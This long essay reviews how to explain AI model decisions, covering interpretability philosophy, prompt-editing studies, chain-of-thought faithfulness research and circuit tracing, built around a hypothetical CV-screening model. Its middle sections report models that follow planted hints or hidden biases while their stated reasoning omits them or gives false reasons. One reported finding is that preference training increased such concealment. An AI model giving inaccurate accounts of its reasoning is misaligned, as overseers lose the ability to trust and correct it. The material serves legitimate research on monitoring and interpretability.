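Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that trained neural networks are far easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their resulting properties. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, in that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be much simpler than its eventual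 connections.

A stronger claim is that if understanding requires a description people can take in, and the weights have no such description, then the architecture, objective, learning rule and data are all there is to understand.

The data are the weak point of this claim, because they are far from short. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), which discusses image-recognition networks, raises the question of whether a description of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The data can't be left out, because the same 100 lines of code can produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises lorries, so the code cannot explain why we got one rather than the other. It also seems premature to give up on finding a short description of the weights. Only certain sets of weights perform well, and these may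 share essential properties that can be stated briefly.

A further difficulty is that having the recipe is not the same as understanding what it will produce. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, observe that developers have complete access to the learning process and still find much of it surprising. In the simplest case, where the network learns from one example at a time, the optimiser changes each weight as follows:

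new w_i = old w_i − ε × g_i(w, x, y)

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, x is the example and y is its correct label. The gradient g_i measures how the error would change if only w_i changed. The rule is easy to follow, but g_i depends on w, all the weights in the network, so every weight affects how every other weight changes, and the changed weights then determine the next gradient. Stein and Raidl call this feedback and argue that it makes a simple chain of causes hard to trace through a training run.

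They also stress sensitivity to starting conditions and illustrate it with a formula from population biology. The formula replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting at 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, while starting at 0.52 gives about 0.996. Although the rule is simple, a person can hardly guess the result without doing the calculation.

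Stein and Raidl's evidence that neural networks behave similarly concerns the method for drawing the random starting weights, not the individual weights. In Glorot and Bengio's 2010 experiments, changing the range from which the weights were drawn altered one type of network's error on new data by up to 12 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that a network learned its task with one method and failed to learn it with another. These networks are old, and developers now have more experience choosing such settings. But Stein and Raidl argue that the choice still rests largely on trial and error, because people cannot foresee even the general character of the result.

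A defender of Lillicrap and Kording can answer that we rarely need the whole training recipe, since a single imbalance in the examples may explain the screening model's leaning. This answer works only if the leaning depends on a feature of the data that we can state briefly, and there may not be one. If the leaning came from the combined effect of millions of unrelated sentences, the training would be no easier to describe than the weights.

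### An explanation inside the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful that a model's weights can explain what it does. They argue from generalisation, the ability to handle cases that were not in the training data. Data from the world reflect its regularities, and a network that does well on new cases must have picked up some of them. It must therefore have internal structure, by which they mean that a shorter description of it is possible. On their "explanatory view", the network therefore already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which interpretability aims to extract.

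A proposed explanation of a model is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the activity in the model's successive layers. Suppose one researcher thinks a screening model adds a bonus to the first applicant's score, and another thinks it subtracts something from the second's. Both accounts may predict the same choices. If the model does compute scores for the two applicants, looking at how those scores change from layer to layer could show which account is right.

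People may be unable to follow the extracted explanation, because a model may use concepts that no human has. We could learn some of these with effort, as students learn the concepts of physics. Others might be impossible to translate into human terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Their principle of explanatory optimism is, roughly, that alien concepts play little or no part in the behaviour that matters. The strong form claims that people could understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour.

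Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture because they offer no argument that it is true. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it, but that does not show that the principle holds. The principle covers intelligences within a certain "explanatory complexity class", by analogy with the classes computer scientists use to sort problems. Nobody has yet worked out what such a class would be or how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour, so it is hard to say what would refute the principle.

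The argument from generalisation is also least helpful for the decisions that puzzle us most. It gives a reason to expect structure where a model has learned something real about the world, but a preference for whichever applicant comes first is more likely to be an accident of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. The preference is regular, appearing in 90 trials out of 100, but a regular pattern in the output can result from a tangle of small effects inside the model.

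*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into meaningful parts. Researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a network's activity into components. Depending on the settings, it finds a few broad components or many narrow ones, and there is no principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues don't find this worrying, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. The best division of a network may likewise depend on whether we want to predict its behaviour, change it or detect deception.

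Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it. Some explanations are still better than others. If someone claims that a component gives the first applicant a bonus, switching it off should weaken the model's preference for that applicant, however they divided the network into components.

### Computations without a shortcut

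Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, doubts that we should expect an understandable mechanism. His reason is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. The days of the week, by contrast, allow a shortcut. A million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one, so the weekday a million days from now will be the same as tomorrow's.

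Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), builds models of learning that are simple enough to draw. One is a grid of cells in which each row is determined by the row above, using one of two simple rules at each position. "Training" means switching the rule at a random position and keeping the change unless it makes the result worse. Wolfram used this procedure to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 rows and then dies out. It found different solutions when the random changes came in a different order, and most of them looked complicated and seemed to work only by chance. A person can design a simple solution by using the second rule at just one well-chosen position, but training normally doesn't find it.

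Wolfram also used similar grids to train a system to compute a simple mathematical function. He concludes that machine learning picks out computations that suit the purpose from a huge supply of complicated ones, rather than constructing orderly mechanisms. He compares the result to a wall that somebody builds from whatever stones are lying around. The wall has its particular pattern because those were the stones available. He therefore thinks that we cannot expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

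Trained systems could still have an explanation even if all this is right. Wolfram says that we can trace every step of the computation. Each black cell in his grids is black because of the cells above it and the rule at its position, and each rule is there because of a change that the procedure kept. He denies that we can replace this long account with a short one, but the lack of a short account does not make a model's choices brute facts.

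Wolfram also does not prove that his trained grids are irreducible. He infers it from how complicated they look and from his earlier work on similar systems. It is a further assumption that large language models resemble the grids in this respect, although the essay includes a simplified version of a transformer.

The best reply to Wolfram comes from an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, in which Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that we seldom need to predict every detail. They studied the 256 simplest rules for a row of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. For each rule, they looked for a way to group cells into blocks, discard some of the detail, and still predict exactly how the blocks would change.

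This worked for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks obey rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Large black areas therefore shrink predictably from the edges, even though the fine detail still looks random.

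The result is limited partly because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only simple rule for which such a proof exists, and the only easily predictable description of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found was trivial. It lets us predict only that a certain sequence of five cells, which can occur at the start, will never occur afterwards. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, but he doubts whether these will coincide with the things we care about.

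At least one of them does for the screening model, because the overall preference for the first name is easy to state and predict, even if the mechanism is not.

### What triggers a behaviour and what structures it

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the questions. Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes to show that two explanations of the same action can both be correct. Events in the nervous system may trigger a movement, while what an inner state represents explains why such events produce that movement rather than another.

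Saphra, like Lillicrap and Kording, is concerned with structuring causes, though at a different level. Saphra wants to know how a particular network developed its features, while Lillicrap and Kording look for the general rules from which such networks arise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know the steps by which a trigger, such as the order of the CVs, leads to the output. Wolfram claims that those steps usually have no short description. This is compatible with everything Saphra says about history, and it fits well with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the code is easier to understand than the weights.

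The distinction is less clear for trained models than for Dretske's examples. The hardware and programming behind a cursor exist when the mouse moves, whereas somebody wired the thermostat earlier. A trained model has both kinds of structuring cause: its present parameters and the training that produced them. Somebody who asks why the order of the CVs affects the choice could be asking about either. Interpretability researchers usually examine the parameters and Saphra examines the training, so both can claim to explain why the trigger has its effect.

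Two disagreements remain. The first is over whether people can understand most of what matters in a model's mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that they can, and Wolfram expects that they can't. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to another. The second disagreement is over whether studying a finished model can establish how it works, or whether researchers also need to observe and change its training, as Saphra often recommends.

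### When "training did it" explains something

Critics of training explanations can object that citing training doesn't explain why a model behaved one way rather than another, because training is responsible for everything a trained model does. If the screening model had favoured the second applicant, or neither, we could have said "training did it" with equal confidence.

The objection is correct about the bare statement "training did it", which applies to every leaning that a model could have. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, identify a similar mistake in debates about what language models can do. The "Re-description Fallacy", as they call it, is to think that describing a model as merely predicting the next token or multiplying matrices settles how it performs a task. These descriptions apply equally to a model that does arithmetic properly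 and to one that has memorised the answers.

A training explanation is informative only if it names the part of the training that made the difference. Millière and Buckner describe the theory of causation behind this requirement, interventionism. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, would change the second or its probability. We cannot literally hold everything else fixed in a training run, because changing one example affects all the later adjustments to the parameters. We can only keep the rest of the training setup the same, including the code, the other data and the random seed, and let the parameters differ.

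The imbalance in the company's examples, where the better applicant came first in 1,700 of 2,000, meets the requirement. If it caused the model's preference for the applicant listed first, balancing the order would remove the preference, and listing the better applicant second in 1,700 examples would probably make the model favour the second position. Saying only that training caused the preference would be consistent with any result.

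A good explanation should also show why this cause had this effect. Here the reason is fairly clear, since a model that always answered "first" would be right in 85 percent of the examples without reading either CV. Relying on position is therefore an easy way to reduce error, and an optimiser that adjusts the parameters to reduce error is likely to strengthen that reliance. This does not describe the mechanism, because a network could register the order of the applicants in many different ways.

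The company could also test this explanation without retraining anything. If the 2,000 examples were the only source of the leaning, a checkpoint from just before the model saw them should pick each position about equally often. If that checkpoint already names the first applicant in 90 trials out of 100, the leaning began earlier, and the company should look for its source in pretraining or an earlier stage of post-training.

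## Changing the prompt and asking the model for its reasons

Changing the prompt is an easy way to get evidence about a model's decision, because it requires only permission to send the model requests. An investigator sends the same prompt many times, counts how often the behaviour occurs, then edits one feature of the prompt and repeats the count. If the rate changes by more than chance would explain, that feature is part of what triggers the behaviour. Asking the model for its reasons is even easier, and prompt edits can show whether those reasons are true.

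### Editing one feature at a time

The company has already swapped the CVs in its screening model's prompt. It could also ask which applicant is weaker. If the model still names the first applicant in 90 of 100 trials, it tends to name whoever comes first, whichever question it is asked. If it names the second applicant in 90, it tends to judge the first applicant favourably. The original trials fit both explanations equally well.

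Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. They ran several models on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 percent of the responses and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. The investigator then tried roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt per case, some to support the cause it had proposed and others to rule out other causes. Another model answered the yes-or-no question for every response before and after each edit, so the rates of the behaviour could be compared. Each investigation cost one or two dollars.

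Thirty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. For a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and for the difference between two such rates it is about 13. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points. They counted it as having no effect if the rate moved by 15 points or less, and excluded edits with changes in between, so an edit with a weak effect can be counted as having none.

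### A function traced correctly and described wrongly

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly, but in 26 of 30 responses it then described the range as ending at or near max, for example as 2 to 9.

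The investigator changed the prompt in different ways and measured the error again. Karvonen and colleagues report these rates:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
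| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters really do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The names affect how often the error occurs, since the arithmetic was the same under all of them. Changing either name removes most of the error, so it depends on the two appearing together. The rest of the script has no effect, because the error was just as common without it.

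The investigator's report goes beyond these results in two places. It says that the names create an expectation that overrides the model's own reasoning, but no edit tested this mechanism. It also lists as refuted the idea that the model avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful, but asking for bugs halved the error, so that idea may be partly right. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as established, and expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong.

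We also can't infer from such cases that most odd behaviour has a clear trigger, because Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. Their filter for a concrete cause removed between a third and two thirds of the test items. The rewording did change Sarah to Anna, but knowing this would not help anyone predict the name in the next story. The choice of name may therefore be primitive in the weak sense that its explanation does not generalise.

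### Whether the stated reasoning mentions the cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-8B, a small model, was prompted to write a short story about two television shows from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had drawn two shows at random. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so the stated reason doesn't explain the choice.

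Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked an option because the correct answers in the prompt's examples had always been in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned this. Among later models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. The paper also cites a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

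More recent models still leave hints out of their written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions that each could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer in the text around the question. All eleven followed the hint to some extent, often without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint, the largest increase of the eleven. For two other models the increase was only 3 points.

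The results changed when the models had to calculate which answer the hint recommended. Most models rarely followed the hint without saying so, and Opus 4.8 still followed it often but almost always said so. One explanation is that a model has to write out a calculation it cannot do internally, which lets a reader see it. But Dhoot and colleagues could not rule out that the models were less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly. If the first explanation is right, the screening model's reasoning is unlikely to mention the order of the CVs, because noticing which one comes first takes no calculation.

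How often a model's reasoning records the influence of a cue also depends on where the cue appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, showed 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's opinions and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those opinions. For all 15, the reasoning did so less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's own message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the models had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

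Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend on the kind of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. People who see only the final answer miss many acknowledgments. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count that found acknowledgments of a hint in 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of answers.

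### Job applications that differ in one detail

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in decisions much like the screening model's. They gave seven models from 2025 pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, such as gender or religion. They looked for attributes that had a statistically significant effect on the decisions, but that the models cited in their reasoning in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

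Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other. The unmentioned effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the gender and race effects favoured women and applicants whose names suggest they are Black.

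These figures are stronger evidence of an influence across the whole set of applications than on any single one. Each model answered each version only once, so sampling noise may have flipped some decisions. In those cases the model was right not to cite religion, so 12.4 percent may understate how often it mentions religion when religion does affect the decision. Sampling both versions of each application 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompts, would distinguish the flips caused by religion from those caused by noise.

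### Asking afterwards

We can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Karvonen and colleagues tested such explanations by giving them to other models, which had to predict whether a particular edit would change the first model's behaviour. Explanations from models without special training in explaining themselves did not improve these predictions over those made from the conversation alone.

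The form of the question strongly affects the model's reply. In one test, users asked for a verdict on a moral dilemma and added their own opinion. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B why it had given its verdict, its replies cited the user's opinion in about 1 percent of cases, whether or not the opinion had affected the verdict. When they asked whether removing the opinion would have changed the verdict, the reply was always yes. Neither set of replies therefore shows whether the opinion made a difference in a given case.

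A more elaborate prompt can make a model's explanations look better without making them more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of asking models for an edit to the input that would change their answer. When models were asked to identify the important words first, their explanations resembled human ones more closely but matched the models' behaviour less well.

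### Training a model to explain itself

Training can make a model much better at explaining its own answers, at least when the possible cause is known. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The copy got both parts right in 83.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model, which seldom predicted any change.

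Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, reached 58.1 percent when trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its own workings that another model lacks. Strictly speaking, the trained copy was explaining the original Qwen, whose parameters stayed fixed, and training might have changed the copy's behaviour.

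In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while penalising it for drifting from that behaviour. It still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements and 63 percent for refusals. So the model had learned to do more than repeat its training examples. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

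Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no sign of privileged access when they tested more varied behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using about 24,000 examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. They suggest that the advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or may appear only with more data. So far, the evidence for privileged access comes mainly from narrow tasks in which researchers already know which cue to ask about.

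Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits to the prompt but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. An investigator can test whether a particular edit matters by making it and seeing whether the model's response changes.

### Why the trigger has its effect

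Editing a prompt identifies what triggers a model's decision, and can show that the model's stated reason is false. It does not explain why the model responds to the trigger as it does. In most published code, a function with parameters called max and min probably returns values between them, so Gemma may have learned the error from its training data. But a version of Gemma that had learned the same habit another way would react to the new names in the same way.

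Likewise, further edits to the prompt would not settle whether the screening model's leaning comes from the 2,000 unbalanced examples or from pretraining.

Running the same prompts on checkpoints from different stages of training can narrow the search for a decision's origin. Dhoot and colleagues did this with OLMo-3, whose developers have published such checkpoints. The model followed hints most often, and was most open about them, after training on example answers. After training on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more, and it tended to construct an argument for the planted answer. Training can therefore change how truthfully a model reports its reasons. The comparison covers one model family and 100 questions, and it identifies a stage of training but not which examples mattered.

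### From "the model cannot say why" to "there is no why"

A recruiter who asks the screening model to justify its choice will probably get a paragraph about experience and qualifications. Even if the company shows that this paragraph is false and the model offers nothing better, the choice may still have an explanation, as hint experiments show. In these experiments, researchers plant a hint that affects the models' answers and can make the effect disappear by removing the hint, yet the models often fail to mention it.

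A model's silence about a possible cause can be some evidence that the cause had no effect. How much depends on how often the model mentions such a cause when it does have an effect. Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in about 1 percent of cases whether or not the opinion had mattered, so its silence is not evidence either way. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues that used exam questions with hints, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B cited the hint in 38 percent of cases where the hint had changed its answer and in 3 percent where it had not. If we start out thinking the hint was as likely to matter as not, this model's silence raises the probability that it did not matter from 50 to about 61 percent. Something other than the hint could still have caused the answer.

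A failed search for a trigger is better evidence than the model's silence, but it can also mislead. One model in the same study replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to the programming language MATLAB. The investigator found that it also did this in other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. Someone who had edited everything except the language might have concluded that nothing triggered the behaviour. If the model had plotted sine waves in every language, the prompt might have contained no trigger, but training could still have explained the habit.

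## Examining the mechanism inside a trained model

Two models could react in the same way to every edit of a prompt and still compute their answers differently. To find out how a particular model uses the order of the CVs to choose a name, researchers have to record its internal activity as it runs, change parts of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's parameters, which many developers do not release.

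### Finding features and the connections between them

As a network processes a prompt, each of its units produces a number called its activation. Researchers can rarely read a mechanism directly from these numbers, because most units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept shares its units with others. Researchers therefore train a second network that re-expresses the activations in terms of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that is absent most of the time and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas.

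*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used on its own models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and other layers that process the information at each position. The second network is trained to imitate these processing layers, with penalties for inaccuracy and for using many features at once. As a result, only about a hundred features are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text in which it is most active.

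Replacing the original processing layers with the features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original in half the cases on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and keep the attention the same as in the original. With these corrections, the copy's output on that prompt matches the original's.

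The direct influence of one feature, s, on another, t, is then a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of "say Austin". The total input is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows each feature as a point and each influence as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. The reduced graph usually has a tenth of the points and explains about 80 percent of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

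The graph describes the copy, and the original might work differently. So the last step is to turn a group of features down or up in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin during training, because the two often occur in similar sentences.

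The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city. Together these activated "say Austin" features, which made "Austin" more likely. An apparently weaker shortcut also ran from the Dallas features to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. Finally, when they replaced the Texas features with the California features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

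The swap provides a contrastive explanation. The Texas features explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", because exchanging them changed the answer even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that change.

The shortcut still matters when interpreting such experiments, because switching off one route doesn't change the answer if another route is enough to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

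### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own impression, and the cases they published come from the successful quarter. They say that even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism. Better tools might succeed more often, so the figure does not refute explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people could understand most of what matters in a model. But a developer who used this method to explain an odd choice would probably fail.

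One reason tracing fails is that the graph contains error nodes. They influence other parts of the graph, but nobody can interpret them and no arrows lead into them, so their influence cannot be traced further back. In a sample graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error nodes. In a much worse case, they used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software. Claude refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, and they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

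An error node measures the difference between the original model's activity and the copy's. It affects the answer and nothing in the graph explains it, but it is not a primitive element in the model's decision, because the original model computed that activity from the prompt and the parameters, like everything else.

The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved that information. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options. Their graph traced the answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows a "(b)", which does not explain how the model picked 1945 over 1776. After further work by hand, they found three features that were active on correct options and played a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.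 The screening model would probably present the same difficulty, because its prompt also lists options and a model can relate two CVs at different positions only through attention.

A graph of active features also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer. They are active by default when somebody asks about a person, but a familiar name suppresses them. If the model invents an answer, the explanation may be that these features were off. Researchers can find such features by comparing two prompts, for example one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

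### Swapping words the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic for finding concepts that a model is using but has not mentioned. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the scores of all possible tokens, now or later in the text, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives each token a direction, a pattern of activation that tends to make the model say that token at some point. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, or swap it for another while leaving the rest of the activity unchanged.

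Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", contains the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" was strongly present in the model's middle layers. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the model's top answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

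Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the animals worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", so that exchanging the animals also exchanged the numbers, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

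Another of their experiments involved a choice between two labels, like the screening model's task. The researchers gave the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the model chose A, and directions for words like "repeat" were present. After a sad one, it chose B, and directions for "switch" and "change" were present instead. When the researchers swapped these directions between the two prompts, both choices flipped. This is a single example, and the prompt named both strategies, but it identifies something inside the model that made the difference between choosing A and choosing B.

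Other behaviour does not depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. It then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently also tracks the language in another way, which the replacement did not affect. In a different test, the model broke lines at about the right width, although no number for the line's length appeared in the lens. Such numbers did appear when a question required the model to count.

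*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of this research for general readers, compares the difference to the one between a deliberate plan and the brain's automatic control of posture. The difference matters for odd tendencies because a leaning towards the first CV could work like the line breaks, in which case no word for it would appear in the lens. The lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations and cover only concepts that fit into a single token, so a search that finds nothing there leaves most of the model unexamined.

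### Several circuits that pass the same tests

A successful intervention shows that a proposed mechanism fits the model. Other mechanisms might fit equally well, and a large model has too many for anyone to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough to test every candidate.

One of these networks had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and give 1 if either is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which steps it was carrying out and where.

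The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give all the right outputs when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then worked out which logical steps the units in each circuit could be performing, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from two ways of computing XOR and searching for units that matched the intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if they responded correctly when the researchers replaced their activations with ones from a different input. Both ways of computing XOR had perfect matches, 159 in total.

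The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

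All these networks are tiny compared with language models and have a different architecture, so the numbers may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

I think some of these accounts conflict less than you would expect from the numbers. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same steps, but a network may well do the same thing twice, much as Claude has two routes from Dallas to Austin. A circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed could do the job alone, but the whole network may not rely on it. The many readings of a single circuit are harder to reconcile, because they attribute different steps to the same units.

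If researchers find a circuit behind a model's decision and it passes their tests, they have an explanation that fits, but they should hesitate to call it the only one. This does not make the decision primitive, because every number in the computation is known and the difficulty is that too many descriptions fit it.

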